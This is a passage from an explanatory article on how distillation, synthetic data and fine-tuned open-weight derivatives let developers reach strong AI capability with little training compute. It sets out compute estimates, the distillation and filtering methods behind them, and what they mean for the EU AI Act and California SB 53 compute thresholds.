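# Distillation, synthetic data and fine-tuned derivatives as low-compute routes to frontier AI capability

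## Training compute and why rules count it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union and California use it to decide which models need oversight. When a model's training compute exceeds a fixed amount, called a compute threshold, a legal duty or presumption applies to its developer. This approach assumes that a highly capable model takes a great deal of computation to make, which has generally been true.

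Developers can get capability with less compute by reusing what an existing model has learned. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output probabilities or written text of another, the teacher. Synthetic data is training data that a model generates, rather than data that people wrote or recorded. A developer can also skip the most compute-intensive stage of training by starting from a base model, which has already finished its large general training run. Some base models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and train them further. Training an existing model further, or altering its weights in any other way, produces a derivative.

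### What happens in a training run

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. It handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and training adjusts the parameters until the model predicts the next token well. Training consists mostly of multiplying and adding decimal numbers, and each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

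FLOP measures the total number of operations, whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

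Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns language and much of its knowledge of the world by predicting the next token across a huge body of general text. Post-training is everything after that, and turns the text predictor into a model that follows instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. Not every developer uses both. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's Llama Team (2024) chose supervised fine-tuning, a filter that keeps only the best of several generated answers, and a method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, because it judged more complex reinforcement learning less stable and harder to scale.

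### Estimating the total

A short formula gives a good estimate of pre-training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets it out for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. To process one token, the computer multiplies each of the model's N parameters by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N in total. This process is called the forward pass, and it ends in a prediction.

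Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how the prediction error would change if each parameter changed slightly. That costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because the computer has to trace the error both to the parameters of each layer and to the layer's inputs. So the backward pass adds 4N, and each training token costs about 6N. Over D training tokens the total is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

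The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues show that this is a small share of the total when the model's internal width is well above one twelfth of that length. Meta pre-trained Llama 3 on 8,000-token passages, for which one twelfth is about 680, and large models are many times wider than that. The formula also assumes a dense model, in which every parameter is used to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N should count only those.

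Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, is dense and makes a convenient test. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The Llama Team reports the same figure, 3.8 × 10^25. A single A100 running at its full rated speed would need about 200,000 weeks to perform that many operations. The formula also works for OpenAI's much smaller GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It gives 3.15 × 10^23, and the model table in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23.

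Running a finished model takes only the forward pass, so each token requires about 2N FLOP, a third of what training on it requires. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is roughly 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At full speed, one A100 would do the computation for a thousand-token answer in under three seconds. Generating text with a teacher model to train a student also takes about 2N FLOP per token, where N is the teacher's parameter count.

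### Why regulators chose compute

Compute appeals to regulators in large part because a developer chooses N and D before the run begins, so it can be estimated before there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, concede that capability tests and direct estimates of risk are better guides to danger. But both are much harder to carry out, and neither is available early enough to serve as a first filter. The number of users, another possible measure, is unknown until release.

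Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can estimate the total compute without seeing the model or its data. In Europe, this is possible but not yet common practice. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, with members of the European Parliament and researchers among its supporters. The groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use.

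Rules that count training compute depend on a link between compute and capability. The evidence for that link comes from scaling laws, fitted curves that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, the size of a model's error in predicting text, and found that it falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.050. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts loss by about 11%, a pattern that held across eight orders of magnitude of compute.

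Loss does not directly measure capability. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of curve to success on benchmark problems, with the negative logarithm of the success rate falling towards a floor as a power of compute. The curve assumes that compute is split optimally between parameters and tokens, so a run with a poor split will do worse than its FLOP count suggests. Particular skills can also appear abruptly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic benchmark, and that performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, compute predicts a model's general capability better than it predicts any single dangerous skill.

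Heim and Koessler add that compute tracks cost, which keeps the burden of regulation on developers who can afford it. They also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer who cuts it to get under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker and so less risky model. But they say this holds only for a given architecture and training algorithm. Neither distillation nor derivatives meet that condition, since distillation changes the training method and a derivative starts from an already trained model. Whether using less compute still generally produces a less risky model in those cases is an empirical question.

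Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to capability. In a joint 2025 essay, writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, say that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU AI Act. Post-training has since become far more productive. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, while o1, which received additional training in step-by-step reasoning and takes longer to answer, scored 77%. The writers guess that this additional training used less than 10% extra compute, but this is uncertain because OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 was built from GPT-4o.

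Better algorithms also let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that, for language models, these improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year. Heim and Koessler accept most of this. They claim only that regulators should use compute to identify the models that deserve a closer look, then test those models to decide which safeguards they need. That is much easier to defend than treating FLOP as a measure of danger, but it requires the threshold to catch most of the models that matter.

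### The main thresholds

| Threshold | Source | What it triggers | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines | Treatment as a general-purpose model: technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | Guidance without binding force; the underlying duties apply since August 2025 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025; enforceable with fines since August 2026 |
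| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 | Status as a frontier model: incident reporting, and published safety frameworks from the largest developers | In force since January 2026 |
| 10^26 operations | US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Notice to the government, results of safety testing, reports on the security of model weights | Revoked by President Trump in January 2025 |

The lower EU figure, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). It applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this amount of compute as typical for a model of one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the 6ND formula, such a model would have to be trained on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Llama 3.1 405B was. GPT-3's training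 compute was about three times the figure. The figure is only indicative, so a model above it may not count as general-purpose if its abilities are narrow, and a versatile model may qualify with less compute.

The duties fall on the provider, the party that develops a model or has it developed and places it on the market under its own name. Under a separate test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute.

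Under Article 51 of the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times that much compute. A provider may try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so it can cover a capable low-compute model if someone notices the model first.

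Calls to change the 10^25 threshold have long come mostly from people who want it higher. France and Germany pushed for an increase to spare local companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to a change, which it could make alone by delegated act. Legislators also left the threshold alone in the 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act. The official text, on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, goes from Article 50 to Article 56, skipping Article 51, which sets the threshold. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 with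 the threshold unchanged, as the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) confirms.

Raising the compute threshold would exempt companies that train large but unremarkable models from the rules. It would still miss the capable models that fall below the threshold now, and would probably miss more of them.

### Three meanings of "low compute"

"Low compute" can mean that a model took little computation in total, including the computation behind its teacher, data and base model. It can also mean that the developer used little, perhaps because someone else had already done the rest, or that little counts under a given rule because the rule excludes some of it. A better training algorithm lowers all three figures. Reusing an existing model may lower only one or two, and the compute already used for the teacher, dataset or base model is then called inherited compute.

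The Llama family shows how far training compute and benchmark scores can diverge. Meta released a 70-billion-parameter version alongside its 405-billion-parameter flagship. If the smaller model was trained on the same corpus of about 15 trillion tokens, its pre-training took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of the flagship's. It scored 46.7% on the graduate-level science benchmark, compared with 51.1% for the flagship. According to the Llama Team, the smaller models do well for their size because Meta trained them for much longer than is compute-optimal and used the flagship to improve them during post-training.

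Now suppose that a start-up downloads the 70-billion-parameter model and trains it on another 24 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, the new training uses 10^22 FLOP. A rule that adds the base model's training but ignores teachers would count 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Including the flagship's pre-training brings the total to about 4.4 × 10^25, well above the threshold. (This attributes the whole flagship run to one small descendant, which overstates its share, since Meta had other uses for the flagship.) The highest count for this model is more than four thousand times the lowest.

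Which figure to use depends on the question. The start-up's 10^22 FLOP helps show how many companies could afford to do the same thing. The 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP determines whether this rule would cover the model. The total indicates how much computation somebody had to pay for before the cheap version became possible.

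## How distillation passes capability from one model to another

Distillation began as a way to reduce the computation needed to run large models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a smaller one to reproduce its outputs. The large network made 67 errors on the test set. The small one made 146 when trained only on the labelled images, and 74 when also trained on the large network's outputs. The term now covers several quite different procedures, as Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes.

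### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In ordinary pre-training, the target is the single token that came next in the text. A student can instead train on the teacher's whole set of probabilities for that position. The loss is then:

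L = τ² × KL(p ‖ q) = τ² × Σ p_i × ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the teacher's probability for token i and q_i is the student's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The temperature, τ, divides the logits before softmax, so a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Developers can also mix this loss with the ordinary training loss.

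Suppose the text so far is "She poured the milk into the", and only three words can follow. The teacher's logits for these words are 4, 2 and 0, the student's are 2, 0 and 1, and the temperature is 1. Training moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. The last two columns show that difference for each kind of target.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Change if the target is the word "cup" | Change if the target is the teacher's probabilities |
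|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.867 | 0.665 | +0.335 | +0.202 |
| bowl | 0.117 | 0.090 | −0.090 | +0.027 |
| shoe | 0.016 | 0.245 | −0.245 | −0.229 |

The loss is about 0.23 + 0.03 − 0.04 = 0.22. Both targets make "cup" more likely and "shoe" less likely, but they have opposite effects on "bowl". Training on raw text that ends in "cup" lowers the probability of "bowl" as if it were wrong, while training on the teacher's probabilities raises it, because milk does go into bowls. To learn from raw text that "bowl" is also plausible, the student would need many similar sentences with different endings.

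Raising the temperature gives these secondary preferences more weight. At τ = 2, the upward change for "bowl" rises from 14% to 37% of the change for "cup". The factor τ² in the loss offsets the weaker training signal that a higher temperature would otherwise produce.

Hinton and colleagues argued that such targets carry much more information per example, so a student can often learn from much less data. In one test they removed every image of a 3 from the distillation data. After they corrected a single setting that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" when shown other digits.

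This method needs the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, and normally both models must use the same vocabulary. A developer with the teacher's weights can compute these probabilities and store only the largest to save space. Customers cannot see the logits of most frontier models, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, so the teacher is usually an open-weight model or the developer's own. For example, Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger model, Behemoth, according to Epoch AI.

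### Training on text the teacher wrote

A developer can distil a teacher even if it can get only text from it. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and fine-tunes the student on the answers with the ordinary next-token loss. This works with any model that customers can query, whether or not its provider allows distillation.

Text carries less information per token than probabilities do, because each token shows only one of the choices the teacher might have made. Over many samples, though, the average change is the same. If the teacher completed the milk sentence a thousand times, it would write "cup" about 867 times and "bowl" about 117 times, and the average change for "bowl" would again be +0.027. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post from an AI start-up, makes the general point that sampled text leads to the same objective as the full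 probabilities. Sampling adds noise, however, so training requires more text.

Teacher text also has an advantage over most web text because the developer chooses what it is about. It can consist entirely of step-by-step answers to difficult questions, and developers train many reasoning models on such traces. But good imitation can make a student seem more capable than it is. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, cite earlier research in which students copied a teacher's style closely but remained less competent.

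### Scoring the student's own text

A student trained on its teacher's text is trained only on passages the teacher would write. When the student later generates text by itself, an early mistake can put it in a situation its training never covered, where further mistakes are more likely. Song and Zheng cite a result from research on imitation showing that, in the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the sequence length.

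On-policy distillation avoids this by training the student on its own writing. Thinking Machines describe a version with four steps:

1. The student answers a prompt, and the program records the probability it gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher processes the whole answer in one forward pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each of those tokens.
3. The program scores each token by subtracting the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's.
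4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The student then answers a new batch of prompts.

If the student in the milk example writes "shoe", the score is ln(0.016 / 0.245), or about −2.7. For "cup" or "bowl" it is about +0.26. In a real case, a small student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. The teacher's probabilities penalised the phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

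The average of this score over everything the student might write is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two models' places in the ordinary, forward formula. Forward KL trains the student to cover everything the teacher might plausibly write, while reverse KL mainly trains it to avoid text the teacher is unlikely to write and gives little help with good answers the student never produces. On-policy distillation therefore works best on a student that is already fairly capable, so developers often fine-tune the student on the teacher's text first.

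Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, tested the approach with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 million to 800 million. On average, on-policy distillation improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as earlier distillation methods did in summarisation, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. They also found that the best divergence depended on the task.

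The simplest version needs only one probability per token from the teacher, but the teacher must supply these throughout training, for text the student has just written. *SODA* (2026) points out that this is impossible through an interface that returns only text. Researchers have built substitutes that work without the probabilities. According to *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), any such method has to extract guidance from the teacher's text and apply it to what the student currently writes. One approach trains a separate model to tell the two models' answers apart and rewards the student for answers that resemble the teacher's. Another uses the teacher's answers to write a marking scheme for grading the student. Both give each whole answer a single score, so they lose the token-by-token detail.

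### The three costs

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, to run it, and to train the student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, add the three together. With the approximations of 6N FLOP for training on a token and 2N for a forward pass, their sum becomes:

C ≈ 6 × N_T × D_T + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_S × D_S

N_T and N_S are the parameter counts of the teacher and the student, and D_T and D_S are the numbers of tokens used to train each. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B supplies probabilities for a trillion tokens of text, and a developer uses them to train a student with 8 billion parameters.

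| Cost | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Running the teacher | 8.1 × 10^23 |
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 |

Training the teacher accounts for 98% of the total compute. This is typical when a developer trains a teacher for a single student, because running the teacher takes more compute than training it only if the student is trained on more than three times as many tokens as the teacher was. Running the teacher takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher is more than three times the student's size.

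Meta has already trained Llama 3.1 405B, so a developer who downloads it needs only about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP to run the teacher and train the student. If someone has also published the teacher's probabilities, or text it wrote, the developer needs only the 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP for training the student, about one eight-hundredth of the total including the teacher's training. A company that distils its own flagship into a family of models can spread the teacher's training compute across them. In this example, the teacher's training compute per student would fall below the compute used to run the teacher for each student after about 47 students.

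The compute needed to produce a distilled model depends heavily on whether the total includes training the original model. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, reported that DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, was 40% smaller than Google's BERT and 60% faster, and kept 97% of its language understanding. Epoch AI puts the compute used to train DistilBERT at 3% of BERT's, but this excludes the training of BERT itself, which the distillation required. Including it brings DistilBERT's total to slightly more than BERT's.

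### When distillation beats ordinary training

Earlier evidence on whether distillation improves pre-training was mixed. Google had reported gains for its Gemma models, while another team found that distilled models performed worse. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, ran a large controlled study of when distillation helps. Their models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Some experiments varied the student's size and data while keeping the teacher fixed, and others varied the teacher while keeping the student fixed. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, at a temperature of 1, which had produced the best students in preliminary tests.

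From these runs they fitted a formula for the student's loss on text it had not seen. In simplified form it is:

L_S = L_T + g × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss on the same kind of text, and A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The factor g reflects how hard the teacher is for this student to imitate. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it. The teacher's size and training data mattered only through their effect on L_T.

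A better teacher lowers L_T but raises g, because its predictions are harder for the student to reproduce. The student improves at first, but beyond a certain point the second effect outweighs the first and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It depends on how well each model can learn, not just on size, so a student that is larger or trains for longer can make use of a better teacher.

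The study then compared distillation with ordinary pre-training at equal compute. When a teacher already existed, distillation produced the better student up to a certain amount of compute, which grew with the student's size. Beyond that amount, ordinary training caught up. When the compute budget also had to cover training the teacher, ordinary training always produced the better model if only one student was needed. Busbridge and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since otherwise learning from data indirectly would beat learning from it directly. For large budgets that cover both models, the best teacher would be only slightly larger than the student, so there would be little reason to train a frontier model just to produce one small student. Distillation therefore saves compute mainly by reusing a teacher that somebody has already trained.

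The study is limited evidence about frontier models because it measured loss rather than capability, and its largest models were small by current standards. Song and Zheng also point out that these laws describe distillation on existing text, while in on-policy distillation the training text changes as the student learns. The evidence on that method comes from comparisons with reinforcement learning.

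### On-policy distillation against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning typically gives a reasoning model one score for a complete answer. However long the answer is, the score can show that it is wrong but not where the error is. On-policy distillation scores every token, so the student should learn more from each answer.

In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team describes using this to build its smaller models. The two largest dense and mixture-of-experts models in the family, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, went through four stages of post-training. Six smaller models skipped those stages. They trained on text from the larger models, then wrote their own answers and learned to match the larger models' logits. The team says this took a tenth of the GPU hours, a measure of how long the chips ran, and gave better results. For the model with 8 billion parameters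 it reported these figures, which Thinking Machines reproduce:

| Training | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher text | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The hours cover only the final stage. They exclude the student's pre-training and all of the teacher's training, including its reinforcement learning.

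Thinking Machines tried to replicate the result, first fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter base model on 400,000 prompts with teacher-written answers, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% with about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP, split almost equally between the teacher and the student. They estimated that reaching 70% by fine-tuning on more teacher text would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute. The lower figure applies if someone else has already generated the text. They extrapolated this range and did not run the larger fine-tuning job. They also took the compute for reinforcement learning from the Qwen report and assumed that it was roughly equal to the compute for that job.

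The first round of fine-tuning took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, including the compute the teacher used to generate text. This was seven times as much as the on-policy stage. Both are far below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the on-policy stage would reach only if it were repeated about 60,000 times.

In the same post, Thinking Machines describes training a base model with reinforcement learning, then using the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher in a seventh to a tenth of the training steps. Because distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, Thinking Machines estimates that it needed 50 to 100 times less compute. It attributes the saving to the fact that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for strategies that work. Once one model has found a strategy, another can learn it without repeating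 the search.

*Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) is the most careful test so far, and its results are much less favourable to on-policy distillation (OPD). It compared OPD with GRPO at equal training FLOP, using Qwen3 students of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from those that score above the group's average. It uses about 10N FLOP per token, where N is the student's parameter count. OPD adds a forward pass by the teacher, so with a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, each token takes almost five times as much compute as in GRPO.

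With separately trained teachers, reinforcement learning generally gave higher accuracy than distillation for the same compute. This held even on the training questions where a teacher should help most, those that the teacher usually solved and the student never solved in 32 attempts. On a programming benchmark, reinforcement learning reached 46.4% with 0.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while distillation from the 32-billion-parameter teacher peaked at 28.7% after using more than a hundred times as much compute. The distilled students also tended to write longer and longer answers, which increased the compute further. When the student wrote one answer per question instead of eight, distillation outperformed reinforcement learning in mathematics, but not in programming or when training mixed several subjects.

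Distillation worked well when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The student matched the teacher's mathematics score with about a fiftieth of the compute that reinforcement learning had needed, which agrees with the lower end of the Thinking Machines estimate. With eight answers per question, it needed about a sixth. But the teacher has to be trained first, and anyone who wants a single mathematics model can simply use the teacher, since distilling it would only add to the total compute.

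Liu and colleagues do not overturn the Qwen result. They tested only the basic form of the method, and in their main comparison of teachers the students scored below 40% on competition mathematics, against 74% on AIME 2024 for Qwen's student. Distillation may help more in longer training runs that start from a stronger student. GPU hours and FLOP can also diverge, because a chip can process a finished answer far more efficiently than it can write one. Still, access to a strong teacher does not guarantee a tenfold saving. Similarity between teacher and student seems to matter a great deal, as the students came closer to their teachers when both ranked the same tokens as likely from the start. Song and Zheng report a related problem, that a teacher's accuracy in mathematics declines as it continues from longer stretches of a student's work.

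The 2026 study did find one case in which distillation reduced total compute. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to turn copies of one base model into separate specialists in mathematics and programming, which took 10.7 × 10^18 FLOP. Distilling both into a single student added only 5%. The student matched a model trained on both subjects together, and the whole process, including the specialists' training, used 42% less compute. With four subjects, it used 32% less. When the four-subject student learned from a single outside teacher instead, it scored zero on most of the tests, even though that teacher was stronger overall than any of the specialists. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese open-weight models, also combine specialists this way, but they have not published a comparison of total compute.

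## Synthetic data: what it costs to make and what it adds

Synthetic data includes the teacher-written text used in distillation. It also includes data from models no stronger than the one in training. A developer who relies on that kind of data has no better model to copy, so the improvement has to come from somewhere else, usually from compute spent on generating and checking. The boundary with distillation is blurry in practice:

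| Training data | What the generating model contributes | Is training on it distillation? |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger model's answers, stored as a dataset | The answers | Yes, and any number of students can reuse them |
| A model's own answers, minus the wrong ones | The attempts, from which a test or grader selects | Not in the usual sense, as there is no stronger teacher |
| Web pages that a model has rewritten | Wording and format, while most facts come from the page | Partly, if the rewriter is stronger and adds explanations |
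| Practice environments with tasks and graders | The tasks, simulated tools and marking rules | Only if the student copies a stronger model's attempts |

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) uses generated environments to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent can learn from a stronger model's recorded attempts, which is distillation, or from its own attempts through reinforcement learning.

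### Generating and filtering

A model can produce training data better than its own average output if something else picks out the good parts. The usual procedure is:

1. The developer collects questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with tests.
2. A generator model writes many different answers to each question.
3. A checker accepts or rejects each answer. It may run the code, verify every step of a formal proof, or be another model that grades the answer against written criteria.
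4. The developer discards the rejected answers and trains the student on the rest. The student may be the generator itself, which can then write the next batch.

Suppose a generator is right 10% of the time and writes 1,000 answers, so 100 are right and 900 are wrong. Suppose also that the checker accepts 95% of the right answers and, by mistake, 1% of the wrong ones. The training set then contains 95 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which makes it 91% correct. In general:

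share correct = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of the generator's answers that are right, s is the share of right answers the checker accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. With s at 95%, the results are:

| Generator is right | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 51% correct | 91% | 99% |
| 1% of the time | 9% correct | 49% | 91% |

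Questions that are harder for the generator need a stricter checker. This is one reason the method works best in mathematics and programming, where checks are reliable and take little compute. Even there, a check that compares only final results will accept a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

A student trained on the filtered set can outperform the generator because it imitates only the successes. The checker adds information the generator lacked by identifying which attempts were right. If the generator had a 10% chance of answering each question correctly, 22 attempts would give it a 90% chance of solving a given question at least once. Training then makes the student more likely to answer correctly on the first try. Real questions vary in difficulty, however, so the filtered set contains more answers to easier questions and none to questions the generator never solves.

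When a question has no answer key, developers can generate several answers and treat the most common one as correct. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes using this method for phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. The team dropped questions on which every answer agreed, as too easy, and those on which the answers were entirely inconsistent, as too hard or ambiguous. Choosing the most common answer helps when wrong answers differ from one another, but it fails when the generator keeps making the same mistake.

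For some tasks, the developers also worked backwards from existing code. A model wrote an instruction that would call for the code. The developers kept the pair only if code regenerated from the instruction closely matched the original. Describing a program is generally easier than writing one, so this gives the student model good answers to requests that the generator might have answered badly.

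### The cost of discarded samples

If the developer keeps only a fraction k of the output of a generator with N_G parameters, generating each kept token takes about 2 × N_G / k FLOP. Training a student with N_S parameters on that token takes another 6 × N_S FLOP per pass.

If the developer keeps a tenth of the generated tokens, generation takes 20 × N_G FLOP per kept token, where N_G is the generator's parameter count. For a model that generates its own training data, that is 3.3 times the compute of one training pass over the kept tokens. The ratio is much higher when a large model generates data for a small one. If Llama 3.1 405B writes ten billion tokens and the developer keeps one billion to train a student of 8 billion parameters, generation takes 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, about 170 times the 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP needed for one pass of training. The gap is smaller if the student trains on the same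 data repeatedly, and larger if a large model grades the answers, because the grader has to process the rejected ones too.

The finished dataset does not show how much compute was used to make it. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of a developer who keeps either the best of 10 responses or the top 1% of 100. The second choice takes ten times as much compute for each kept response. The study concludes that there is no consistent amount of compute per sample. A developer who logs every generated token can still work out the total. That total matters in the EU because, according to Epoch AI, the AI Act counts synthetic data generation as training compute.

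### AlphaGo Zero and phi-4

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, is an extreme case of generating data taking more compute than training on it. It used no human games. For each position, its neural network suggested moves, and a search explored how the game might continue after them to produce better suggestions. The network was then trained to predict the result of the search, which made the next search stronger. Repeating this made the program stronger than every earlier Go system, including those trained on games by human experts.

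Erben and colleagues estimate that it took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each Go move and 10^11 to train on it. Generation therefore took 540 times as much compute as training, and a count that covered only training would have missed 99.8% of the total. Go suits this method unusually well because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who won, while few uses of language have such exact rules.

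Generating synthetic data for phi-4 took less compute than training the model. Microsoft trained phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens, of which 40% were synthetic and another 15% were web pages that a model had rewritten. By the 6ND formula, pre-training took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data took a quarter as much, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, though it does not show its calculation and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. Microsoft trained on the synthetic data almost 14 times over, and generation's share of compute would have been larger with less reuse. Pre-training and generation together come to about a tenth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, not counting the compute used to train the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

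The student beat that teacher on some tests and fell far behind on others:

| Test | phi-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56.1% | 50.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 80.4% | 74.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.0% | 39.4% |

Leaked test questions probably do not explain the mathematics result. phi-4 also outscored much larger models on American school competitions held in November 2024, after Microsoft had collected all the training data. But phi-4 benefited from GPT-4o's judgments of paired answers during post-training as well as from filtered pre-training data.

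The factual score is partly due to size, since Qwen 2.5, another 14-billion-parameter model, scored only 5.4%. The data also contributed, because a model can practise reasoning on problems it has made up but has to learn facts from a source that contains them. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter test model on synthetic data alone. It scored 12.1 points higher than phi-4's predecessor on HumanEval and 4.9 points higher on MATH, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When rewritten web pages made up half the data, the TriviaQA loss shrank to 7.7 points.

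### Synthetic text in Olmo 3 and Kimi K2

Most companies do not disclose how much synthetic data they use, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives figures. The institute pre-trained the models mainly on web pages, scientific PDFs and code, then added midtraining, a shorter run on carefully chosen data before post-training. Synthetic sources supplied about 57.5 billion of the 100 billion midtraining tokens. That is only about 1% of the tokens in the two stages, since the pre-training corpus was around 6 trillion tokens.

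To choose among datasets, the developers typically mixed a sample of each with an equal amount of web text and trained briefly on the mixture. Some of the results were:

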